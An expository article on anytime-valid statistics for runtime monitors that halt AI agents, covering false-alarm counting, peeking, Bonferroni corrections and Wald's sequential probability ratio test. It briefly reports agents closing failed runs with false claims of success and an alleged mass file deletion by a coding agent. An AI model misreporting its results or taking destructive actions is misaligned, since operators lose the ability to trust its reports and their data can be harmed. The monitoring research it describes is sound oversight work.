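# Anytime-valid statistics for deciding when a runtime monitor should halt an AI agent

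## What a runtime monitor decides and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task through a series of actions. It calls a tool, reads the result, edits a file or clicks a button, until it reports the task finished or reaches its step limit. A run is one attempt at one task. A runtime monitor is a second program that reads the run as it happens and can raise an alarm, which may halt the agent.

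A runtime monitor checks the agent after every step, but ordinary tests and confidence intervals guarantee their error rate only for a single check. Repeated checks push the actual rate above it. Anytime-valid statistics provides methods whose guarantees hold at all steps together, whatever rule decides when to stop. How useful such a guarantee is depends on how errors are counted, and people who build monitors count them in several incompatible ways.

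### The monitoring loop

At each step the agent acts, its environment responds, and the monitor receives a score, then either lets the run continue or raises an alarm. In *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), the score comes from a verifier, which is either a language model that reads the run so far and estimates the probability of success, or a process-reward model trained to judge single steps of reasoning. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) instead monitors an agent that operates a desktop computer, using telemetry such as token counts, changes on the screen and phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces each step to a yes or a no. In a simple version, a step is flagged when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) applies the same loop in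 robotics to vision-language-action policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

An alarm doesn't have to end the run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) mentions halting the output, calling in a stronger verifier and asking a person to review. Chen and colleagues add handing the remaining work to a cheaper model, passing the task and its error history to a more capable one, or making the agent choose a different next action. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) rolled flagged runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and restarted them there. This rescued 45% of failures, against 16% for a control that only resampled. The harm done by a false alarm depends on the response. When Kumar and colleagues simulated a hard stop at every alarm, they saved 28.3%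 of output tokens, but the share of tasks fully solved fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. Handing flagged runs over instead of stopping them avoids that loss.

Checking a run only at the end wastes money on runs that fail. Failed runs in the desktop experiment were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so they cost more. Early stopping saved Chen and colleagues 34.46% of the tokens that a small coding agent would otherwise have used. The agent's own closing report may also be worthless. Of 71 failures that Kumar and colleagues recorded, 64 ended with a claim of success and none with an admission of failure. Even a reliable verdict at the end comes too late to change the run. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show a run in which their monitor raises its first alarm at step 13 and the failure becomes official at step 20. Some actions are also hard to undo. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs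 run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

### False alarms, missed failures and delay

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that it rejects only when the evidence against it is strong enough. For a monitor, the null hypothesis is roughly that the run is healthy, meaning that nobody should halt it, and an alarm rejects that hypothesis. A false alarm is an alarm in a healthy run, and a missed failure is a failing run that ends without an alarm. Recall, which statisticians call power, is the share of failing runs in which the monitor raises an alarm before the end. A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but also zero recall, so neither number is very informative without the other.

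In the evaluation by Chen and colleagues, 22 of 120 held-out runs succeeded when left alone and 98 failed. The monitor stopped three of the 22, a false-alarm rate of 13.6%, and 29 of the 98, a recall of 29.6%. Only 9% of its 32 alarms were false. That share depends on how common failure is, so a guarantee on the false-alarm rate does not limit it. If 98 of the runs would have succeeded when left alone and 22 would have failed, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate and recall would have raised about 20 alarms, about 13 of them false.

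The step at which the alarm goes off is a stopping time, written τ. The term means that anyone who has seen the run up to step *t* can tell whether the alarm has already sounded. "The first step with two tool errors in a row" qualifies. "The last tool error of the run" does not, because recognising it takes knowledge of the future. If the alarm never sounds, τ is infinite. The run-level false-alarm rate is then the probability that τ is finite in a healthy run, and a monitor controls it at level α if

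$$P(\tau < \infty \mid \text{healthy run}) \le \alpha .$$

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a failure and the alarm. Published figures often measure something else under that name or a similar one. Schirmer and colleagues report the fraction of the run that has passed when a correct alarm comes, and *Progress Probes $P^2$* reports the mean alarm time counted from the beginning. Both average only over the failures that the monitor caught. A monitor that catches only blatant early failures can therefore show an excellent delay, so the figure should be reported with recall. Kumar and colleagues instead measure the time from the alarm to the end of the run and find a median of 31 steps. That figure is arguably more useful to someone who wants to rescue the run.

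A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and all other assumptions of the test are true. Under these assumptions, a single planned test has at most a 5% chance of producing a p-value of 0.05 or less.

A fixed-sample 95% confidence interval is a range computed once, from a number of observations chosen in advance, by a method whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes a long series of such intervals, not any single one.

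*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misinterpretations are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. The most common mistake, applied to a monitor, is to read an alarm at α = 0.05 as a 95% probability that the run is failing.

### Four units for the same false alarms

Suppose a monitor fires by mistake on 0.1% of healthy steps, independently from step to step, and that every run lasts 100 steps.

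| Unit | What it counts | This monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Per step | Chance that a given healthy step sets off the alarm | 0.1% |
| Per run | Chance that the alarm ever sounds in a healthy run | $1-0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$ |
| Per deployment | False alarms in 1,000 healthy runs | About 95 |
| Average run length (ARL) | Mean number of healthy steps before a false alarm | $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$ |

This monitor is right on 99.9% of healthy steps, but it would still interrupt about 95 of an operator's thousand healthy runs a day, and the operator would probably switch it off. Reducing the run-level false-alarm rate to 5% requires a per-step rate of about 0.05%. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the thousand runs to at most 5% requires a run-level rate of about 0.005%.

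The term "false alarm rate" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Sadhuka and colleagues use it for the run-level probability, which is 9.5% here, while Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, use it for the reciprocal of the ARL, which is 0.1% here.

ARL comes from change detection, the study of streams whose behaviour may shift at an unknown moment. Such a stream may have no natural end, and a monitor that watches it forever will usually raise a false alarm eventually, so ARL measures how long that takes on average. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, describe the aim as the longest possible ARL with the shortest possible delay. For runs that end, a mean can mislead. A monitor that fires at step 1 half the time and at step 1,999 otherwise also has an ARL of 1,000, but it halts half of all healthy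 runs at the first step. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, prove a stronger guarantee for their detectors. With an alarm threshold *A*, the ARL is at least *A*, and the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* steps is at most *m*/*A*. To keep that bound at 5% over 100 steps, *A* has to be 2,000.

For an agent that attempts separate tasks, the run-level false-alarm rate is the natural default, since a false alarm spoils the run. From here on, α denotes this rate.

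### Two meanings of "healthy"

Monitors also differ in the null hypothesis they test. Many test the outcome null, which is that the run will end in success. Sadhuka and colleagues, for example, explicitly take as their null hypothesis that the final output is correct. Others test the process null, which is that the process still behaves as before. Dubey fits a monitor only to healthy runs, and it raises an alarm when a new run stops resembling them. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) takes its process null from control theory. A barrier certificate is a function meant to show that a controlled system stays out of unsafe states. The monitor tests whether the condition behind the certificate still holds once the system is in use, and it limits false alarms to α per episode.

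Either the process null or the outcome null can be true while the other is false. Kumar and colleagues describe a document-editing task in which the agent carried out its plan smoothly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style. The process null was true as far as the telemetry showed, but the outcome null was false. The reverse happens when an agent runs into trouble and recovers. Phrases that signal a change of approach occurred in 83% of the failed desktop runs, but also in 45% of the successful ones. An alarm in one of those successful runs is a false alarm under the outcome null, but may be a correct detection of odd behaviour under the process null. A new model version can also make every run look unfamiliar even though all of them still succeed.

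So a 5% false-alarm rate against one null hypothesis is not interchangeable with a 5% rate against the other. The choice of null hypothesis also determines what data the monitor needs. The outcome null requires past runs with known results. The process null requires only a record of normal operation, but after an alarm someone has to determine whether the unusual run is a bad one.

### Wrong from the start, or wrong partway

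Some runs are bound to fail from the first step, like the document task with its mistaken plan. Every score then comes from a failing run, so evidence can accumulate from the beginning. Other runs start well and go wrong later. Huang and colleagues traced a failed attempt to repair a phone's picture messaging that began the same way as a successful attempt at the same task. In the failed run, the agent then called a tool it did not have and repeated its repairs without changing the network mode. The early scores in such a run are normal, and they count against an alarm if the monitor adds up every score since step 1.

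When a run is wrong from the start, the delay is the alarm step. When a run goes wrong partway, the delay is counted from the onset, the step at which the failure begins, which the monitor is not given. There may also be very little time to raise an alarm. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs that another group assembled, Dubey found that 61% of the 771 failures ended within three steps of onset, and only 53 left nine steps or more. A method that needs ten steps of evidence can't do much for runs like these, whatever its guarantee.

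### The flag example

All later calculations use the same invented example. A run has 100 independent steps, and a checker may flag each one. It flags 10% of steps when the run is healthy and 40% when it is failing. The monitor may raise a false alarm in at most 5% of healthy runs, so α = 0.05. A run can fail from the start, with a 40% flag rate throughout, or partway through, with the rate rising from 10% to 40% at the onset of failure.

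These numbers are more favorable than real ones. The flag that Chen and colleagues learned from data was raised far more often. Over the monitored stretch, its running average stayed at or below 68% in at least 31 of 34 successful training runs, and at or above 88% in only about 59 of 146 failed ones. Assuming independence between steps is an even bigger simplification, because many of their conditions count events over a window of recent steps, so a flag at one step makes a flag at the next more likely.

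The calculations also ignore overshoot. The evidence changes in a jump at each step, so it usually lands slightly past a threshold when it crosses one. Assuming it lands exactly on the threshold simplifies the formulas but slightly changes the results.

If the monitor checks only once, at step 100, healthy runs are easy to tell from runs that fail from the start. On average, a healthy run has 10 flags by then and a failing run has 40. A rule that raises the alarm at 16 or more flags raises a false alarm in 4.0% of healthy runs and catches practically every failing run. But by step 100 the agent has already used its whole budget and done whatever damage it was going to do.

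## Why checking a confidence interval at every step raises false alarms

Suppose a monitor computes a 95% confidence interval after every step and raises an alarm the first time the interval excludes the healthy value. A healthy run avoids a false alarm only if every interval contains that value, and each new interval is another chance to miss it. The false-alarm rate over the whole run is therefore higher than 5%, the error rate of a single planned interval. How fast the rate rises with more steps depends on how much data the intervals share.

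### Fresh intervals and running averages

The worst case is a monitor that discards its old data and builds each interval from new, independent observations. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software library for checking AI systems after deployment, describes such a case, in which every week brings a fresh batch of data and a fresh estimate. Each interval contains the healthy value with probability 1 − α, so all *t* of them do with probability (1 − α)^*t*, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

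$$1-(1-\alpha)^t .$$

At α = 0.05 that is about 64% after 20 looks and 99% after 100.

A monitor that watches a single run usually keeps all its scores and updates a running average, so successive looks share most of their data. For independent scores, the correlation between the standardized averages at steps *s* and *t* (with *s* < *t*) is $\sqrt{s/t}$. It is 0.995 between steps 99 and 100, so the last look adds almost no new information, but only 0.32 between steps 10 and 100. The false-alarm rate therefore grows more slowly than it would if each look used new data, but the increase is still serious.

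In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how slowly the chance of a false alarm rises with repeated testing. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces their figures for normally distributed measurements and fair coin tosses, with a test at the 5% level after every observation. The table compares these figures with the formula above and the flag example.

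| Looks | Fresh interval each time | Running average, normal data | Running average, fair coin | Flag example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.4% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 24.8% | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 32.0% | 17.1% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37.4% | 22.7% | 17.3% |

The coin figures are lower because the number of heads can only be a whole number. Even five heads in a row have a two-sided p-value of 6.25%, so a test at the 5% level can't reject the null hypothesis during the first five tosses. R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reran the coin case with 10,000 simulations, and nearly all the results matched the exact values to the first significant figure. The null hypothesis in the coin case is a rate of one half, so the figures do not apply to a checker that flags 10% of healthy steps.

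The last column fills that gap. In the flag example, the monitor raises the alarm when a one-sided 95% interval for the flag rate lies wholly above 10%. This happens if there are two flags within the first three steps, three within eight, four within 14, and so on up to 16 within 100. Checking only at step 100 gives a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. Checking at every step raises the rate to 17.3%, more than three times the 5% that the operator allowed. Over half of these false alarms come in the first 20 steps, and the second half of the run adds less than four percentage points to the rate.

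### Why the rate still tends to 1

The figures for running averages climb so slowly that they might seem to level off somewhere below 100%. They don't. Write $\bar X_t$ for the average of the first *t* scores, μ for the healthy mean and σ for the standard deviation of a score. The distance between the average and the healthy mean, in standard errors, is

$$Z_t=\frac{\bar X_t-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt t},$$

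and the usual 95% interval excludes μ exactly when $|Z_t|$ exceeds 1.96. For independent scores with a finite variance, a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm states that, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{Z_t}{\sqrt{2\ln\ln t}}=1 .$$

$Z_t$ keeps returning to values close to $\sqrt{2\ln\ln t}$, however long the monitor has been running. That curve grows without bound, so $Z_t$ eventually exceeds 1.96, 5, or any other fixed threshold, even though nothing is wrong.

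It also rises very slowly, from 1.75 at step 100 to 2.29 at step one million, which is why the table shows a gradual increase. The averages at steps 100 and 200 have a correlation of 0.71, the same as those at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so each doubling of the data adds about the same opportunity for the average to cross the limit by chance. A 100-step run contains fewer than seven doublings, but there is no limit to the number in a run that never ends.

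For an agent with a step limit, the practical problem is the 17% or 37% false alarm rate in the table, and the theorem shows that this rate rises with more checks. For an always-on monitor, the theorem rules out every fixed multiple of the standard error, however large. Intervals that stay valid no matter how often they are checked, called confidence sequences, must widen relative to the standard error as the data grow.

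### Peeking, from card guessing to A/B tests

Statisticians knew about the problem long before anyone monitored software. In 1940 William Feller discussed whether some striking results in card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception came from stopping at a favorable moment. Medical researchers had good reason to check results early, since continuing a trial after the answer is clear harms patients. In 1974 Klim McPherson, who had co-written the 1969 calculations, warned doctors about the problem in a two-page note. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit the note with the first simple table for clinicians, which showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%.

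The word "peeking" became common with A/B tests, in which a website shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compares the results. When a dashboard refreshes all day, the experimenter is tempted to stop as soon as the p-value looks good. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows a screen from a commercial platform on which both versions were identical. The displayed "chance to beat baseline" rose above 95% at one point, and anyone who had stopped then would have declared a winner. The paper notes that stopping at the first p-value of 0.05 or less has a false-positive rate of 100% if the test may run forever. At 10,000 observations, it puts the inflation at "over 30%", presumably in percentage points, since the 1969 figures for normal data already imply about that much after 100 looks.

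Telling people not to look was the traditional advice. Johari and his coauthors instead took the view that "the user is right" to want early answers, and changed the statistics. They defined an always valid p-value by the requirement that, for every stopping time *T* and every *s* between 0 and 1,

$$P(p_T\le s)\le s$$

when the null hypothesis is true. An ordinary p-value satisfies this only if *T* is a number fixed in advance. The commercial platform Optimizely adopted the method, and Johari and others presented it at a conference two years later in *Peeking at A/B Tests* (2017).

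Some practitioners think the warnings against peeking went too far. Flynn correctly points out in *Peeking Not Considered Harmful* that looking at the results is harmless by itself and becomes a problem when a look can end the experiment. A screen that plots an interval only for the engineers' curiosity therefore has no false-alarm rate to inflate, but a monitor that may halt the agent at any step makes a decision at every look, so its false-alarm rate is fully inflated.

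More sophisticated measures of evidence can also raise too many false alarms when checked at every step. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, simulated 10,000 sequences of up to 500 fair coin tosses and tested for fairness after every toss using two measures, with a nominal error limit of 5%. The first was a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the tosses under a heads rate of 0.65, fixed beforehand, with their probability under the true rate of 0.5. It led to false rejections in 4.2% of the sequences. The second replaced 0.65 with whatever rate best fitted the tosses so far, and false rejections rose to 22.5%. Refitting causes more false rejections because it always selects the rate that makes chance variation look most like evidence against a fair coin.

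### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest repair is to divide the error budget by the number of looks. If a run has at most *T* steps, the monitor tests each one at level α/*T*. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

$$P(\text{any false alarm})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\alpha}{T}=\alpha .$$

This holds however strongly the looks depend on each other, which is the method's main advantage. Over 100 steps with α = 0.05, each look gets a level of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. A normal-theory interval must then extend 3.48 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, making it 78% wider.

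In the flag example, the corrected monitor needs four flags within the first five steps to raise an alarm, or five within eight, and so on up to 22 within 100. Among runs that fail from the start, the uncorrected monitor catches half by step 6, while the corrected one takes until step 18. The corrected monitor still catches nearly all of these runs before step 100, so the main drawback of the correction is delay.

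Much of that delay is unnecessary. The corrected monitor raises a false alarm in only about 0.4% of healthy runs, although the operator would accept 5%. The sum in the inequality counts overlapping errors separately, and the errors from successive looks at a running average mostly overlap. Rounding to whole flags lowers the false alarm rate further. An exact calculation for normal data can be much less strict. For ten looks, McPherson allowed a level of 1.07% per look, where Bonferroni allows 0.5%. For 20 looks, Ludbrook gives 0.8%, where Bonferroni allows 0.25%.

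The other weakness is that someone has to choose *T* before the run begins. Agents often have a step limit that can serve as *T*, but it may be a poor choice. If the limit is 100 and most runs end by step 20, each test is stricter to allow for 80 looks that the monitor seldom takes. If an operator extends a run beyond *T* and the monitor keeps testing at the same level, the guarantee no longer holds. If there is no limit, α/*T* shrinks to zero.

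A false-alarm budget α can be divided among infinitely many looks if the shares are unequal. For example, the levels $\alpha_t = 6\alpha/(\pi^2t^2)$ add up to exactly α. But with α = 5%, the share at step 100 is only 0.0003%, which leaves the monitor almost unable to detect a failure that begins late. Clinical trials use refined versions of this idea, called α-spending functions, to decide how much of the budget to use early and how much to keep for later.

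The Bonferroni correction also requires each separate test to be valid. It works even when the looks are dependent on each other, but it doesn't correct a p-value calculated on the false assumption that the scores within a look are independent, and with real agents they usually aren't.

### Falling rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, here called a policy, on numerical rewards it receives after each step. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sought to detect when a trained policy starts to do worse because its surroundings have changed. Their null hypothesis, a process null, is that the rewards still behave as they did in a set of recorded reference episodes.

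Rewards within an episode are correlated and their distribution changes over time, which an ordinary confidence interval around the mean reward does not account for. Each action changes the state from which the next one starts, so a stumble lowers the rewards for many steps, and rewards at the start of an episode differ systematically from those in the middle. In 10,000 episodes of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner, Greenberg and Mannor found correlations that lasted for hundreds of the 1,000 steps. The strength of the correlation between two steps depended on when they occurred in the episode as well as on the gap between them. In Pendulum, where the policy keeps a pole upright, the variance of the reward differed between steps by up to five orders of magnitude.

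Their solution treats the whole episode as the independent unit. From the reference episodes they estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the reward at each step varies and how it moves together with the others. For a vector of new rewards *X*, the test statistic is the weighted sum

$$s=\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X,$$

where **1** is a vector of ones, and the test reports a deterioration when *s* falls below a threshold. If the steps were uncorrelated, each reward's weight would simply be one divided by its variance, so noisy steps would count for little. For normally distributed rewards and a drop of equal size at every step, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has higher recall. A second version handles drops that affect only part of the episode by concentrating on the steps that look worst.

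That settles a single test. In operation, the monitor repeats it many times per episode, each time over a short and a long stretch of recent episodes. Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold for this repeated use by simulation, a procedure that they call BFAR:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, with replacement, and join them into one long healthy record. The dependence inside each episode stays intact.
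2. Run every test along this record, exactly as the monitor will in operation, and write down the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times, and choose the threshold that only 5% of the smallest p-values fall below.

The simulation thus measures the inflation directly and corrects for it. In HalfCheetah, the monitor ran two tests at each of 40 checks per episode over 50 episodes, for a total of 4,000 tests. A Bonferroni correction would have set the level of each test at 0.00125%. BFAR can be less strict because the simulated records reflect how much the tests actually overlap.

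The experiments covered HalfCheetah, Pendulum and a walking humanoid, with 100 test sequences for each scenario. False alarms stayed close to the intended 5% for every statistic, including the older ones used for comparison. With only 100 sequences, the standard error of each estimate is about two percentage points, so the results rule out a far higher false alarm rate but not a true rate of, say, 7%. The 5% limit applies to a whole stretch of 30 or 50 episodes, which is much stricter than 5% per run.

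The new tests greatly improved recall. When the researchers raised the penalty for applying force, these tests detected the change in every sequence in all three environments, usually within a few episodes. In Pendulum, a test on the plain mean reward missed the change even when that penalty was tripled. CUSUM, an older method that keeps a running total of evidence, also did poorly in these scenarios, as did Hotelling's test, a standard method for comparing several means at once. However, a test based on the weighted sum can miss some changes. It failed when the pendulum was lengthened, which lowered some rewards but slightly raised the ones with the largest weights. Only a mixture of the new and older tests performed well in every scenario.

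Detection "within a few episodes" is too late to halt a run in progress. The study shows how to detect that a policy has got worse across runs, but notes that critical failures require detection in less than one episode. The 2026 monitors for barrier certificates and for language-model agents instead provide a guarantee for each episode or run.

GLIDE, which also monitors whole deployments, averages the error rate over all batches so far and raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on that average exceeds a limit set by the operator. The bound is valid at all batches together, so the chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen level for as long as the monitor runs, and GLIDE doesn't need a simulated record of fixed length. The null hypothesis allows small deteriorations that keep the average error rate below the limit, an option that Greenberg and Mannor left for future research.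 Where human labels are scarce, GLIDE can combine them with many cheap automatic ones. However, because the average includes the whole history, a change that follows a long healthy period takes longer to detect.

### Where repeated checks do little harm

Repeated checking inflates the false-alarm rate less in short runs than in long ones, but even three steps can more than double the intended rate. With normally distributed scores, checking a running average at the 5% level gives a false-alarm rate of about 8% after two steps and 11% after three. Using a fresh interval at each step gives 9.8% and 14.3%. In the flag example, three checks give a rate of only 2.8%, because so few flags are possible that the test at each check is far stricter than its nominal 5%.

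A single check planned in advance doesn't inflate the false alarm rate, even if it comes before the end of the run. If the monitor in the flag example checks only at step 20 and raises the alarm at five or more flags, it halts 4.3% of healthy runs and catches 95% of those that fail from the start. The Bonferroni monitor has caught only 61% of those failing runs by then. A single check may be enough if failures are known to show from the first step and waiting 20 steps is acceptable. But it can't prevent damage done before step 20 or catch a failure that begins after it.

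Frequent checks are also harmless if the threshold already accounts for them. Suppose an engineer replays past healthy runs, records the highest score each one reached at any step, and sets the threshold so that only 5% of these maxima exceed it. The maxima already include the effect of repeated checks, as they do in BFAR, so correcting for it again would only delay the alarm. The false alarm rate stays at 5% of healthy runs as long as new runs resemble the old ones and the monitor checks no more often than it did in the replay.

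## The sequential probability ratio test

The Bonferroni correction and the replay of past runs both take a test designed for a single look and raise its threshold to allow for repeated looks. Abraham Wald instead designed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) for data that arrive one observation at a time, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the test either accepts one of the two hypotheses or continues to the next observation.

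### The ratio and its two boundaries

The test compares two fully specified hypotheses. For a monitor, one distribution $f_0$ describes the scores of a healthy run and another, $f_1$, describes those of a failing run. If the scores are independent, the likelihood ratio after *t* steps is the product of the per-step ratios. Its logarithm is a running sum:

$$\Lambda_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln\frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)} .$$

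The operator chooses a false-alarm rate α and the share β of failures that the monitor may miss. The monitor raises an alarm when $\Lambda_t$ reaches $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, clears the run when $\Lambda_t$ falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$, and otherwise waits for the next step.

The argument for these boundaries is short, and the MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give it in a few lines. Write *B* for the upper boundary before taking logarithms, and consider all the score sequences that set off the alarm at step *t*. Each of them is at least *B* times as probable in a failing run as in a healthy one, because otherwise the alarm would not have sounded. So the chance of an alarm at step *t* in a healthy run is at most 1/*B* times the chance in a failing run. Adding this up over all steps gives

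$$\alpha'\le\frac{1-\beta'}{B},$$

where α′ and β′ are the error rates that the test actually has. The same reasoning at the lower boundary *A* gives β′ ≤ *A*(1 − α′). If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would be equations, and solving them for *A* and *B* gives Wald's formulas.

In practice the ratio overshoots its thresholds, so the formulas are approximate, but the error is small and mostly conservative. The inequalities imply that the actual error rates, α′ and β′, are at most α/(1 − β) and β/(1 − α). With α = 5% and β = 10%, these limits are 5.6% and 10.5%. The inequalities also imply that α′ + β′ never exceeds α + β, so at most one of the two error rates can be above its target.

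### The flag example

A step has a 40% chance of being flagged in a failing run and a 10% chance in a healthy one, so a flagged step adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.386 to the sum. An unflagged step adds ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.405. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the boundaries are ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

In terms of flag counts, the monitor raises the alarm if the third flag comes by step 6, the fourth by step 10, the fifth by step 14, and so on. It clears the run if there are no flags in the first 6 steps, only one in the first 10, or only two in the first 15.

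Wald also found a simple way to estimate how long the test takes. The drift is the average amount that one step adds to the sum. In a failing run it is 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.311, and in a healthy run it is 0.1 × 1.386 − 0.9 × 0.405 = −0.226. Wald's identity states that the expected value of the sum at the moment of stopping equals the drift times the expected number of steps. A failing run ends at the upper boundary with probability 0.90 and at the lower one with probability 0.10, so

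$$E[N\mid\text{failing}]\approx\frac{0.90\times2.89-0.10\times2.25}{0.311}\approx7.6 .$$

The same calculation gives 8.8 steps for a healthy run.

Both figures ignore overshoot. An exact count gives about 9.5 steps for failing runs and 9.8 for healthy ones. The actual error rates are 3.0% and 8.9%, below the 5% and 10% that the operator allowed. The gap between exact and predicted length grows when single observations carry a lot of evidence. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) used the SPRT to decide when several language models had debated a question long enough. In the simulations, one or two rounds were usually enough, and the average debate lasted 65% to 80% longer than Wald's formula predicts.

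### What the optimality theorem guarantees

A fixed test needs 18 steps to match this performance. If the monitor checks only at step 18 and raises the alarm at five or more flags, it gives a false alarm in 2.8% of healthy runs and misses 9.4% of failing ones. The SPRT has nearly the same error rates in a little over half the steps.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no other test can do better on average. Suppose that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, which is one of two known distributions. Take an SPRT with boundaries 0 < *A* < 1 < *B* < ∞, and any other test whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of the SPRT. Then

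$$E_0[N_{\text{SPRT}}]\le E_0[N_{\text{other}}]\quad\text{and}\quad E_1[N_{\text{SPRT}}]\le E_1[N_{\text{other}}],$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for healthy and failing runs. The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong". One might have expected that a test could reach a verdict faster on failing runs if it took longer over healthy ones, but the theorem rules that out.

The original proof had some gaps and assumed that the rival test has a finite expected length. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, filled the gaps and showed that the result holds against every rival test.

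The theorem is about averages, so a particular run can take longer than the fixed test would. In the flag example, the SPRT is still undecided after 18 steps in about one run in ten. The theorem also covers only the two rates the designer wrote down, and another test may be faster if the true rate lies between them. Finding the best test in that case is known as the Kiefer–Weiss problem, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* lists the main papers on it. Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT, one of the proposed solutions, tests an intermediate rate against each of the original two and stops as soon as it can reject either of the original two.

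### Failures that begin after the verdict

The theorem assumes that a run is healthy throughout or failing throughout. If the failure instead begins at step 50, the run looks healthy until then, and the two-sided test clears it, usually within the first ten steps. By step 49 the test has cleared 97% of such runs and raised a false alarm in the other 3%, with perhaps one in a thousand still undecided. Monitoring ends when the test clears a run, so it misses the later failure.

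A verdict of "healthy" is useful when a factory inspects a batch of goods, because the batch doesn't change afterwards. An agent can go wrong at any step, and there is seldom a reason to stop watching it. Monitors therefore usually drop the lower boundary and keep the upper one at 1/α, which is 20 in the flag example, or 3.00 on the log scale. The short argument above still works, since the chances of an alarm in a failing run cannot add up to more than 1, so the run-level false-alarm rate is at most α however long the run lasts. (The one-sided ratio is an example of a test martingale, a process whose expected value stays at 1 while the run is healthy.)

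Within 100 steps, the one-sided monitor raises a false alarm in just under 3% of healthy runs. By step 9, it has caught half of the runs that fail from the start, which takes the Bonferroni monitor twice as long.

Even a monitor that stays on can detect late failures too slowly. After 49 healthy steps, the sum has drifted down to about −11.1. To raise the alarm, it then has to climb 14.1 units at 0.311 per step. This takes about 45 steps, so the alarm would come on average around step 95 of a 100-step run. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative.

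### When the failing rate is wrong

Designers rarely know how often a failing agent will be flagged. Suppose that they assume 40%, but the true rate is 20%. The checker still flags such a run twice as often as a healthy one, yet the drift is

$$0.2\times1.386-0.8\times0.405=-0.047 .$$

For these failing runs, the expected change in the log-likelihood ratio per step is negative, so on average each further step counts as evidence that the run is healthy. The two-sided test declares about 70% of them healthy. The one-sided monitor raises the alarm in about 44% of them within 100 steps, because of chance clusters of flags. With no step limit, that share would remain below 60%.

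The drift turns positive only when the true rate is above 22.6%. In general, if the true rate is *q*, the drift is

$$D(q\,\|\,p_0)-D(q\,\|\,p_1),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the assumed healthy and failing rates and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution describes data from another. A rate of 20% has a divergence of 0.044 from the healthy rate and 0.092 from the assumed failing rate. The SPRT asks which of its two descriptions fits better, and 20% looks more like 10% than like 40%.

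The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the guess about failing runs is wrong, because the proof works for any choice of $f_1$. But a wrong guess reduces recall and lengthens the delay, so designing for the mildest failure worth catching is safer. If the designer assumes a failing rate of 20%, a flagged step adds only ln 2 = 0.693 and an unflagged step subtracts 0.118. The table shows the drift under each design and, ignoring overshoot, the average number of steps before a one-sided monitor raises the alarm.

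| True flag rate | Designed for 40% | Designed for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (healthy) | −0.226 | −0.037 |
| 20% | −0.047, no reliable alarm | +0.044, about 67 steps |
| 40% | +0.311, about 10 steps | +0.207, about 14 steps |

The cautious design takes about five more steps to detect blatant failures, but it can also detect mild ones. Detecting a mild failure takes 67 steps, however, so many 100-step runs with mild failures would still end before the alarm.

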